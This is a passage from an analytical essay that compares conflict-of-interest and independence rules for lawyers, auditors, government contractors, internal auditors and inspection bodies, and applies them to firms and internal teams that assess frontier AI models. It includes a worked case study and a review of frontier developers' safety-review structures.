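As an exception, a conflict that comes from a lawyer's personal interests does not spread to her colleagues if it poses no significant risk of limiting their work for the client. The comments give the example of a lawyer whose strong political beliefs would prevent her from representing someone effectively, but whose colleagues may still take the case. If a lawyer in the firm owned the opposing company, however, her colleagues might hold back out of loyalty to her, and then the whole firm would have to refuse. By this reasoning, one assessor's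 fear of AI would not disqualify her firm, but a managing director's large stake in a developer could, since the staff would know that the director's money was at risk.

In 2009 the American Bar Association added an exception for lawyers who change firms. The comments warn that imputation with "unqualified rigor" would drastically limit lawyers' freedom to move and clients' freedom to choose a new lawyer. A firm that hires a lawyer may now act against her former client, even without that client's consent, if it meets these conditions:

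- The firm promptly screens her from any participation in the matter and gives her no part of the fee.
- It promptly sends the former client a written notice that describes the screen, and agrees to answer questions and objections.
- She and a partner certify that they have complied, at reasonable intervals if the former client asks and again when the screen ends.

A screened lawyer can keep her normal salary or an agreed share of the partnership's profits, but she cannot receive pay linked to the matter she is screened from. Massachusetts's *Supreme Judicial Court Rules* go further and let the former client ask a court to review or supervise the screen.

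A firm can use this kind of screen only for newcomers. An opinion listed under the Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* concludes that a firm cannot screen existing members from each other's conflicts. People who have worked together for years may already have shared the information a screen would protect, and they have had longer to become loyal to one another.

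The rule is also limited to lawyers. A paralegal's or secretary's conflict does not disqualify the firm, although the firm must ordinarily screen that person from the matter. AI assessment has no licence separating professionals from support staff, so a rule for assessors would have to define the group by the work people do. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the rule by calling a specialist a consultant.

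Imputation hardly applies to government lawyers. Under Model Rule 1.11, a lawyer who joins an agency must stay out of any matter in which she took part personally and substantially in private practice, unless the agency consents in writing. Her new colleagues may still work on it. The comments in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship* describe screening her as ordinarily prudent, but the rule does not require it. They cite the "special problems" of imputation within an agency and the government's need to recruit qualified lawyers. An agency also has a duty to do the work, and often nobody else has the legal power to do it.

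When a government lawyer moves the other way, into a private firm, the firm must screen her from matters she handled in office, give her no share of the fees from them and notify her old agency. Otherwise, her conflict extends to the whole firm. A lawyer's past work can therefore disqualify a private firm where it would not disqualify an agency. This supports letting a public AI testing institute recruit former employees of developers on easier terms than a commercial evaluator can, provided the institute earns no fees from the developers it tests.

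### The people who count in an audit firm

Under US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, whether one person's conflict disqualifies an audit firm depends on who in the firm has it. The general standard in Rule 2-01, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, is that an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not exercise objective and impartial judgement. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, makes the auditor check her own work, or has her act as the client's management or advocate.

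Auditors must meet the SEC's general independence standard as well as comply with its long list of specific prohibitions. SEC staff explain this in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, where they apply the general standard to gifts and entertainment, for example.

The rule on investments covers the firm itself and four groups of people within it, whom the SEC calls "covered persons":

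- everyone on the audit team, including colleagues it consults on technical questions
- everyone who supervises the audit, up to the firm's chief executive, or who sets the lead partner's pay or checks the quality of the audit
- any other partner or manager who has provided ten hours or more of non-audit services to the client, or who expects to do so regularly
- every other partner, principal or shareholder in the office where the lead partner mainly works

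If any of these people, or a spouse or dependant of theirs, directly owns even one of the client's shares, bonds or notes, the whole firm loses its independence from that client. Judge Barbier's corporate debentures, which did not disqualify him from the Deepwater Horizon litigation, would have disqualified an audit firm if a covered person had held them.

Most other employees can own the client's shares without affecting the firm, unless they hold more than 5 per cent of the company or control it. In a 40-person firm with six people on the team, three more supervising them and five other partners in the office, 14 people are covered. If each has a 15 per cent chance of holding the client's shares, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is about 10 per cent. If the rule covered all 40, it would be about 0.15 per cent. A covered person with listed shares can usually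 sell them before the audit begins, so even the 10 per cent figure is less discouraging than it looks.

The SEC also makes an allowance for honest mistakes. A firm keeps its independence if the covered person did not know about the problem and corrected it promptly after discovering it, and if the firm has a quality control system that gives reasonable assurance of independence. A firm that never asks its staff about their investments cannot rely on this allowance. The largest audit firms must have an automated system that tracks the investments of partners and managers. An assessing organisation with 40 staff could probably manage with a spreadsheet if it were kept up to date.

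Auditors who used to work for the client also may not take part in, or be in a position to influence, an audit of any period during which the client employed them. Unlike a fixed cooling-off period, this exclusion varies in length with what the firm is auditing. An AI version could exclude a former employee from assessing any model whose development began before she left. That would suit an industry with uneven release schedules, and it would cover an engineer who built part of a system that took two years to finish.

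### When an auditor goes to work for the client

An auditor who joins a client can also disqualify the firm she left. Section 206 of the U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The SEC's version also covers other people who influence the accounts, such as directors, the treasurer and the general counsel. It exempts anyone who spent ten hours or less on the audit, unless they were the lead partner or the partner who reviewed its quality.

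The required gap is often shorter or longer than a year. Suppose a client's financial year is the calendar year, and it files its annual report every 1 March. The SEC treats the next audit as beginning on 2 March. A lead partner who last worked on the client in February 2026 could become its finance director in January 2027 without affecting the firm. If she worked one more day in mid-March 2026, she would have to wait until January 2028, or the firm would have to give up the audit.

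The rule gives audit firms a reason to care where their staff go next. It also addresses a problem that recusal cannot solve, because the auditor has already left the team. Her former colleagues now have to question someone they used to work for or with, and who knows how they look for errors.

This rule could be easy to abuse, however, if it were copied directly into AI assessment. A developer that disliked a strict evaluator could disqualify it for a year by hiring its lead assessor as head of safety. A public company that tried this with its auditor could choose another large firm, which would apply the same accounting standards, but an AI developer might find nobody else with the right skills. A safer rule would require the evaluator to put new people on the assessment and have an outsider review the departing assessor's recent work. A regulator could still disqualify an evaluator that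 had known about the job negotiations and done nothing. The SEC already requires the largest audit firms to remove anyone who is negotiating for a job with a client from that client's audit, and to review the person's work on it.

The SEC has relaxed its independence rules in places, and it may change them again. Its 2020 amendments focus the rules on relationships more likely to threaten objectivity (SEC, 2020). For instance, a student loan from an audit client no longer matters if the auditor took it out before becoming a covered person. The Center for Audit Quality's *AIA conversation with SEC leaders* reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, may revisit "antiquated" provisions, although no proposal would appear before 2027. The Trusted Professional's *SEC Chief Accountant Clarifies Agency's Approach to Auditor Independence* quotes Hohl denying in June 2026 that the agency wants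 to weaken the standards.

### Separate rules for contractors and their employees

The US government often pays companies to advise it on what to buy, or to test what it might buy. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main set of purchasing rules, deals with a contractor's own conflicts separately from those of its employees. Agencies, courts and the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, usually divide organisational conflicts into three types:

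- **Unequal access to information.** A company learns something non-public under one government contract that would help it win another, such as a competitor's prices.
- **Biased ground rules.** A company helps to write the requirements for a contract and then competes for it. An evaluator that drafted a government's AI testing standard around its own software would have this conflict if it then bid to do the testing.
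- **Impaired objectivity.** A company would have to judge its own products or work, or those of another company whose success affects its income.

The agency's contracting officer has to look for such conflicts early and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before awarding the contract. The head of the agency can waive the rules if applying them would not be in the government's interest. The rules also apply to non-profit contractors.

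Screens help with only some of these conflicts. If one team at a company has seen a competitor's prices, the company can keep that team away from its own bid. But the Government Accountability Office has treated such separation as almost irrelevant to impaired objectivity, because the company has the same interest in the result whichever employees do the work. Priya's firm has this problem, which the contracting rules identify more clearly than the rules for lawyers or financial auditors do. The contracting rules also apply when no shareholding or former employee is involved.

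The rules on employees' personal conflicts are narrower. They cover people at a contractor who help an agency with its purchasing, for example by evaluating bids or writing specifications. The contractor has to collect disclosures of their financial interests, including those of close family and other household members, and keep conflicted employees off the affected tasks. It must also report violations to the contracting officer. So an employee's shares do not normally disqualify the contractor, as long as it moves her to other work. The personal rules may not apply to an evaluator that tests AI models for a public safety report, because nobody is using the tests to decide what to buy.

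The regulation has traditionally covered organisational conflicts in subpart 9.5, on contractors' qualifications, and employees' personal conflicts in subpart 3.11, on improper business practices. In January 2025 regulators proposed moving the organisational rules into part 3, next to the personal ones. The government then began rewriting the whole regulation, and the rewrite seems to have left the two sets of rules in their separate parts. Agencies adopted the new text one by one, before formal rulemaking, so an evaluator should check the wording in its own contract.

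### One firm under four sets of rules

Leila leads an assessment of developer D at a 40-person evaluation firm. She left D eight months ago and still owns D shares worth $400,000. Jonas works in the same office but not on the project, and his wife is an engineer at D. The firm earns 30 per cent of its income from D. Each of the rules above can be applied to the firm by analogy, though none was written for AI evaluation.

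Under the lawyers' rules, the answer depends on who the client is. If D hired the firm, Leila's shares would not be a problem, since they would give her a reason to serve D well. Her old job would not matter either, since she would not be acting against her former employer. Neither Jonas's marriage nor the 30 per cent would be a problem. Because the lawyers' rules protect the client, in this case D, they would allow an arrangement that would alarm a reader of the report.

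If a regulator hired the firm to examine D, Leila would have to step aside because her financial interest would be opposed to her client's. Her shares would probably not disqualify her colleagues, and the firm could screen them from what she learned at D. But D would still be a client of the firm for other work, and a firm cannot act against one current client on behalf of another without informed written consent from both. Screening would not remove that conflict, which would exist even if D provided only 1 per cent of the firm's income.

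For the financial auditors' rule, assume that D is the audit client. Leila's old job keeps her off any audit of a period when she worked there, even if she sells her shares. Her shares also mean that the firm is not independent while she is on the team, because team members are covered persons. If she is an ordinary employee and leaves the team before the work starts, she stops being covered and the firm can continue. If she is a partner in the office that leads the audit, she is covered whether or not she works on it, so she has to sell. If D is still a private company and doesn't allow the sale, the firm cannot do the audit.

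Jonas matters only if he is a partner in that office or belongs to one of the other covered groups. His wife's job does not count against the firm, because she does not keep or influence D's accounts. Her shares in D would normally count, but the SEC makes an exception for an office partner whose spouse unavoidably receives shares as part of her pay. Once she is allowed to dispose of them, she must do so within 30 days. The SEC's definition also includes "shareholders" in the lead partner's office. If an evaluation start-up gives its staff equity, a literal reading could make everyone in that office a covered person.

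The SEC sets no percentage limit on fees, so the firm's 30 per cent falls under the general standard. That share is double the international benchmark for listed companies and three times the British one. A reasonable investor might well object, but the firm could not be sure of this in advance.

In the contractors' case, a US agency hires the firm to test D's model before deciding whether to buy it. The firm must take Leila off the task because of her shares. Jonas has no role in the contract, so the personal rules do not apply to him. The 30 per cent is the main obstacle, since the firm could lose its largest client over a bad result. The agency would have to find another evaluator for D's model, effectively reduce the conflict, or waive the rules.

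If Leila were a federal judge, her shares would disqualify her, and even after she sold them, her recent job at D would probably raise reasonable doubts about her impartiality. Her colleagues on the court could still hear the case.

| Rules applied | Leila | Jonas | Can the firm continue? | Facts the rules ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, with D as the client | Can stay | No restriction | Yes | Leila's shares and old job, Jonas's marriage, the 30 per cent |
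| Lawyers, with a regulator as the client | Steps aside | No restriction while he is off the project | Only with written consent from D and the regulator | How much of the firm's income D provides |
| Financial auditors | Steps aside before work begins, and also sells her shares if she is a partner in the lead office | His wife may have to sell her shares if he is a partner | Yes, if a reasonable investor would accept the 30 per cent | His wife's job as an engineer |
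| Government contractors | Steps aside | No restriction | Only if the agency resolves or waives the conflict over fees | Jonas's marriage |
| Judges | Steps aside | No restriction | Yes, as a court would | Jonas's marriage, and fees, which courts do not earn from the parties |

Four of the five rows remove Leila, who has the most obvious conflict, but her financial interest may be smaller than the firm's. A 5 per cent fall in D's shares would cost her $20,000. If the firm's income is $10 million a year, losing D would cost it $3 million, or $75,000 for each of its 40 employees, and replacing Leila would not change that.

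Jonas has little effect under any of them. That seems right if he is a junior employee who never discusses the project. It would be wrong if he edited the final report, decided Leila's bonus or advised her team about D's systems. The SEC's definition of covered persons handles these differences best because it is based on who in the firm can influence the audit, including through informal technical advice.

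### Client loyalty, shared profits and public reliance

Lawyers, financial auditors and contractors have different rules partly because they owe their duties to different people. A lawyer's duty is to her client, who can usually consent to a conflict because the client would bear most of the harm. Imputation also protects former clients, who can consent too. Investors who rely on an audit are too numerous and scattered to consent, so the SEC does not let the audited company waive the rule for them. In government contracting, the agency both pays for the work and relies on it, which makes its power to waive a conflict more defensible.

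The US Supreme Court contrasted lawyers with auditors in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The tax authorities wanted to see an audit firm's working papers on the oil company Amerada Hess, and the firm argued that the papers deserved protection like that given to a lawyer's. The Court unanimously rejected that argument. It described a lawyer as a client's confidential adviser and advocate, and an auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to investors and creditors. An AI assessor whose report informs the decision on whether a model is safe to release has the auditor's role, even if the developer pays her.

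Shared profits are another reason for imputation. A partner in a law or audit firm gains when a colleague keeps a client, whereas a government lawyer earns the same salary whichever side wins. This explains much of the difference between Model Rules 1.10 and 1.11. It also suggests imputation should be weaker in a non-profit with stable funding than in a firm whose partners share the fees. However, employees of a non-profit can still lose their jobs if a large funder leaves.

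No profession's rules suit AI assessors completely. The SEC's list of covered persons, with its exception for honest mistakes, is the best model for shareholdings. For former employees, screening the conflicted person from the work, as law firms do, would let the rest of the firm keep working. The contractors' concept of impaired objectivity fits dependence on fees. The lawyers' imputation rule treats one person's conflict as the whole firm's, and applying it to every tie would exclude most experienced firms.

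### Whether screens work

Courts assessing a screen look closely at when the firm set it up. In *LaSalle National Bank v. County of Lake* (1983), a US appeals court disqualified a firm that had hired one of the county's former lawyers and set up formal screening only after the county objected. The same court accepted a screen in *Cromley v. Board of Education* (1994), even though the lawyer for a teacher suing her school board had joined the board's law firm mid-case. The firm had promptly denied him access to the files, told its staff not to discuss the case with him and excluded him from the fees.

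These decisions show what courts will accept, but courts rarely learn of a screen breach that leaves no trace. The best-known evidence in favour of screens comes from Mary Robinson, the former head of the body that disciplines lawyers in Illinois. Since 1990, the state had permitted screens for lawyers who change firms. According to the American Bar Association's *Materials on House Report 109*, Robinson reported that none of 93,000 complaints over fifteen years involved an alleged breach of a screen.

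That is reassuring about scandals but is weak evidence about quiet leaks. A former client who lost a case because of a remark over lunch would not know what had happened and so would not complain. The materials were also compiled to support the 2009 amendment, which the association's own litigation section opposed with a rival proposal. Still, the amendment had broad support, including from the main organisation of companies' in-house lawyers, whose members are clients of law firms and would suffer from leaks. Thomas Morgan, a professor of legal ethics, had opposed such screens before deciding that the profession had changed enough to need them.

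Banks' trading records offer evidence on whether screens work, because trades are harder to hide than conversations. A bank that lends to a company learns confidential information about it, and has to keep that information from employees who manage investments. In *Information Flows within Financial Conglomerates* (2008), Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman found that mutual funds tended to buy shares in companies that had borrowed from banks in the same financial group, and that these purchases did well. They suspected that information passed through informal channels such as personal acquaintance and physical proximity. But *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (2012), by John Griffin, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu, used detailed records of trades through brokers and found little evidence that investors profited from connections to investment banks. Screens evidently don't fail everywhere,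 but Massa and Rehman's results suggest they could fail at an evaluation firm whose 40 employees share one office.

Much of this evidence concerns leaks of secrets, which are only part of the risk in AI assessment. Leila's firm may want to use what she knows about D's systems, within the limits of her duty of confidentiality to D. The greater danger is that she will influence the conclusions, which she could do without revealing anything, by telling a colleague that a test is a waste of time or that D's safety team is excellent. She should not comment on drafts, but her firm could let her answer technical questions in writing and keep the questions and answers with the report's evidence, so that a reviewer could see what she had contributed.

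AI evaluators have a practical advantage over law firms, which long relied on locked cabinets and promises. Most of an evaluator's work happens on computer systems that can restrict access to test results and record who opened each file, and a reviewer could check those records at the end of the project. The records would not include spoken conversations, so the firm would still need signed undertakings and a manager outside the project who was willing to enforce them.

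The legal model depends on notifying the former client, who has a strong motive to challenge a weak screen. D has no such motive, so before the work begins, the firm should describe Leila's screen to the regulator or buyer that will rely on the assessment. The published report should describe it too. If the firm had to explain why its lead assessor's shares did not matter, it might choose another lead.

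## Developers' internal assessment teams

Suppose Leila had never left developer D and now works on its internal safety team, testing its models. A strict test of the individual would remove her because D pays her salary and she owns its shares. It would also remove her colleagues, leaving nobody to do the work. AEF-1's recusal rule would exclude everyone who holds D's equity. A colleague paid entirely in cash would still fail a rule that treated an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, as section 208 does with US officials' outside jobs.

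Rules for internal teams therefore allow the reviewer to work for the company. They cover whether she built what she is reviewing, and who can dismiss her or block her report. Passing such a test can make Leila independent of the people at D whose work she judges, though not of D itself. This independence is more limited but still useful.

Aviation offers some evidence of what happens when internal reviewers have no legal protection from interference. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a US House of Representatives committee reported on a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had experienced or perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show whether the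 pressure changed any safety decision. In 2020 Congress made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with these employees' work, and reviewers at AI developers could benefit from the same protection.

### Independence and objectivity in internal auditing

Internal auditors, who check their own employer's controls and report to its directors, have dealt with this problem for decades. The current Global Internal Audit Standards from their international body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, took effect in January 2025. They treat independence as a property of the audit function and objectivity as a property of the individual auditor. A function is independent if it is free from conditions that could prevent it from working without bias.

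The internal audit function's independence depends mainly on its relationship with the board. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board, which must authorise her appointment and removal. At least once a year, she must confirm to the board that the function is still independent. If executives accept a risk that she thinks exceeds what the company has agreed to tolerate, she cannot stop the project herself, but she must discuss the risk with them and, if they do not resolve it, take it to the board.

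The standards test individual auditors partly by their past duties. They presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. Omar, a hypothetical engineer, built D's system for monitoring AI agents and joined its internal audit team in June 2026. He should not audit that system before June 2027, but he can audit D's hiring or data security straight away. He can also advise on the monitoring system if he first discloses his earlier role to whoever asked for the advice.

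The standards give much less guidance on Omar's shares in D, because every colleague who might replace him also works for D. They do require an outside assessor to review the whole function at least once every five years, but the industry replaces its products every few months.

Few frontier safety teams would meet these standards, because they design tests, recommend safeguards and help to improve the models, so they are partly reviewing their own advice. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) proposes adding a separate team that would check whether a developer's risk management works and report to the board. This would somewhat separate the people who run the safety tests from those who judge the tests' quality.

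### Inspection bodies inside the company

ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for organisations that inspect products, installations, processes or services. The 2012 edition divided these organisations into Types A, B and C. The March 2026 edition has only Type A and Type non-A, a change that ISO (2026) says reduces ambiguity.

| 2012 edition | Position of the inspection body | Main condition | 2026 edition |
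|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Independent of everyone with an interest in the item | Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply or use the item | Type A |
| Type B | A separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation | Nobody in the unit may help to design or make the item | Type non-A |
| Type C | A unit that may also inspect for other customers | The same person may not both make and inspect an item | Type non-A |

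The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body for laboratories and inspectors, sets out the new conditions for Type A inspection bodies. A developer's own team could not qualify, because a Type A body may not belong to a legal entity that makes the items the body inspects. Moving the team into a subsidiary might not help, since shared owners, directors or managers also disqualify it if they can influence the result.

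Many outside AI assessors might also fail the Type A requirements. A Type A body may not buy or use the item it inspects, or any similar competing item. Read literally, the rule would exclude an evaluation firm whose staff write code with any leading AI model. An AI version would have to distinguish ordinary use of a product from real dependence on it.

The conditions for Type non-A closely follow those for the old Type C. The organisation must keep responsibility for inspection adequately separate from its other activities. The same person may not design or make an item and then inspect it, unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows one person to do both without compromising the results.

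The new edition is less strict for in-house teams than the old Type B condition, which barred a unit from any design work. A safety team could now design a model's safeguards and have one of its own members test them, as long as that member had not worked on them. The tester would still be judging her close colleagues' work, so a developer that wanted its internal testing to be trusted would do better to keep the old condition.

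It is also unclear what counts as the "same item" in AI. If Omar's monitoring system passes from one model to the next with small changes, he could claim after each release that he was inspecting something new. As with former employees, the bar should last as long as the component is in use.

CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) points out that impartiality, unlike independence, is compulsory for both types. An inspection body may not pay inspectors in ways that influence their results. A bonus for launching a model on time would plainly break that rule. Ordinary shares are a harder case because their value depends on far more than one inspection. EU banking law offers a partial answer, since it bars banks from tying the pay of staff in control functions, such as risk management, to the performance of the business areas they control. An AI developer could apply the same rule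 to its reviewers' bonuses immediately, and could offer them more cash and fewer shares.

Inspection bodies have until March 2029 to move to the new edition, according to Ireland's accreditation body, INAB.

### Where EU law accepts a company's own check

The EU AI Act goes further than either set of standards by letting many companies certify their own systems. It requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a "high-risk" AI system goes on sale. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the developer verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

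Annex VI does not require different people to build the system and to check it. At a small company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the engineer who trained the model could carry out the whole assessment. ISO/IEC 17020 would not normally allow that, even for a Type non-A body.

Under Annex VII, by contrast, a notified body (an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products) examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for further evidence or run its own tests, and it periodically audits the company. The developer still chooses and pays the notified body.

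The choice of route depends mostly on what the system does:

- **Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed high-risk uses:** the developer uses internal control, and no notified body takes part.
- **Biometrics, such as facial recognition:** the developer may choose either route if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise, it must use Annex VII.
- **AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices:** the developer follows the assessment procedure in those laws.

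These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The same agreement moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act relies on internal control because, according to its preamble, professional certifiers have little experience with AI so far. The European Commission may later move more uses to Annex VII, but it has to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. In the meantime the Act relies on deterrence. Authorities can demand the documentation afterwards and fine a company for breaching its main duties, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to check honestly, but the fine usually comes after the system has rejected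 people for jobs or loans.

### Reviewers and builders at three frontier developers

Neither route covers general-purpose models as such, so frontier developers mostly design their own review structures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the commitments these policies usually contain, though the details vary a good deal.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff use them, and adds protection against misuse once the public uses them. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewing a model before employees use it is clearly better than waiting for the public launch,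 because a model can also do damage inside the company.

How much such a review can achieve depends on who may overrule it. The fullest account is in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. It works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests of the model and write a report on its capabilities.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for deeper tests or outside opinions.
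3. If the model has crossed one, the group examines a second report, on safeguards, and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

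The group separates reviewers from builders to some extent, but it has little protection from the executives it advises. The executives appoint its members and chair for one-year terms, which they can renew. They can also decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". A head of internal audit could appeal to directors who had authorised her appointment, but the framework gives the group no comparable route. The framework lets the committee demand information from OpenAI's leadership, so the directors may depend for information on the people whose decision they are reviewing.

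In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, but still called the earlier framework the foundation of its approach. The newer document refers readers to the same decision-making rules. It also requires OpenAI to present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which is responsible for compliance in the EU.

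Parts of this structure may already be out of date. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

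The disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. If specialists are split into separate groups but share a manager outside product development, they may be as free to report bad results as before. However, outsiders will find it harder to tell who is responsible for the overall judgement. ISO/IEC 17020 requires an inspection body inside a larger company to be identifiable within it, which is a sensible minimum for AI developers too.

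Anthropic had fewer decision-makers under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it replaced in 2026. Staff wrote a report on whether a model had reached a dangerous capability, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision. If they decided that the model did not need stronger safeguards, they had to share the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could elect some of the directors, before going ahead. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan understood the models, but a senior scientist who helps direct a company's research is an awkward choice to check it, and under the internal auditors' 12-month rule he could not have given assurance on that research.

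Google DeepMind has concentrated on keeping its tests separate from the model's developers. Its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes "assurance evaluations" by a group outside the development team. The group withholds its test questions from the developers and gives them only general findings, which is a good safeguard against their tuning the model to the test, deliberately or not. This separation does not protect the evaluations from executives who dislike the results. An internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews those results, and the company's chief operating officer has been one of its two chairs.

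At all three companies, someone other than the model's builders has examined the tests, and senior executives have strongly influenced what happened next. This is normal in business, where executives are supposed to weigh risks against benefits. But a statement such as "our safety team reviewed the model" is incomplete unless it includes what the team recommended and whether the executives followed that advice.

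### How much internal review can prove

The best-known early case for internal AI auditing is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They observed that outsiders usually examined a system after its release and could not see its training data or the decisions behind it. An internal team could see both, and could recommend abandoning a product before it hurt anyone. They proposed a five-stage audit, from defining the scope to reflecting on the risks, with written records at each stage. They also acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests.

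Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a research paper about the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Google fired Mitchell two months later and said she had broken its rules on conduct and security. The departures show how exposed a critical employee can be when the people she criticises control her job, though neither followed an internal audit and so neither is direct evidence about one.

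Access remains the best argument for internal teams. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on tasks for long periods. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited use. An outside assessor with a few weeks' access might never have seen these failures.

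Insiders can also act faster. OpenAI could pause access to that model without waiting for anyone outside the company. An outside auditor takes days or weeks to write a report, and someone inside the company still has to act on it.

Internal teams' expertise is a weaker argument for in-house assessment than it looks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessment can complement internal processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems so well. The forum's members are AI developers, which have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Yet the report also acknowledges that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in the original code or biased scoring. People who know a system well can overlook a mistake for years because they know what the code was meant to do.

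Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They consider internal audit alone too lacking in independence to provide credible assurance. They define four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor relies less on the company's word. At the highest level, which nobody can yet achieve, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. An internal team could never give outsiders that assurance, because outsiders would have to trust the team not to take part in the deception.

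The two positions concern different uses of an assessment, so they conflict less than they seem to. A developer that wants to find a flaw before launch needs people with full access who can start immediately, and Leila's shares in D do not stop her from finding it. They may even encourage her, since a disaster would cost her money. But a regulator deciding whether to believe D's safety claims cannot know what Leila found that D chose not to publish, so someone else still has to check the evidence from internal review.

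The distinction will matter more as developers write longer arguments that their own systems are safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a document will be most useful if one group writes it and another, with a different manager, tries to find its weaknesses. A group that does both will probably be thorough only about the risks it has already thought of.

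Under international standards, an outside financial auditor may use a company's internal audit work only after judging whether the internal team is competent, works systematically and has enough standing in the company to be objective. The outside auditor still makes the important judgements herself and repeats some of the internal team's work. An outside AI assessor, including one who works inside the developer for a time, could do the same. She should ask for every recommendation the internal reviewers made over the past year and which ones executives rejected. If they rejected none, it might be because they always listened or because the reviewers had learned what not to recommend, so she would need to interview the reviewers without their managers present.

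## Outside contractors and embedded assessors

An assessor is called "external" because another organisation employs her, which means the developer cannot dismiss her. The developer may still control her work by deciding which files she opens, what she publishes and whether she comes back. She can interview the developer's internal reviewers only if the developer gives her access.

### Four kinds of outside assessor

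A paid red-teamer might be a biologist who spends a week trying to extract dangerous instructions from a model. A consultancy sells assessment alongside other services. A specialist subcontractor works for another assessor rather than for the developer. An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with employee-like access to its systems and staff. The table gives typical terms, but individual contracts can differ.

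| | Who pays | Who controls the scope | Who may publish | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual red-teamer | The developer | The developer | The developer, or the red-teamer with its approval | The developer |
| Consultancy | The developer, which may also be a customer or business partner | Both, by contract | Whoever the contract names | Either side, by contract |
| Specialist subcontractor | The lead assessor | The lead assessor | The lead assessor | The lead assessor |
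| Embedded assessor | The developer, donors or the assessor's own organisation | Both, though the developer grants the access | The assessor, after the developer's redactions | Either side, since the developer can withdraw access |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One lets assessors reuse their work for non-commercial research, but only if OpenAI approves each publication in writing. The contract treats results from unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so assessors could not tell readers what they had agreed to. Under another excerpt, most of the confidentiality lapses after two years, by which time OpenAI would have replaced the model several times.

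OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some decline the money. This policy removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but it does not give assessors control over whether their findings are published. A university biologist who owns no OpenAI shares and accepts a small flat fee would pass any reasonable test of ties to the company, and so would her university, but under these terms she could still find something alarming and have no right to publish it.

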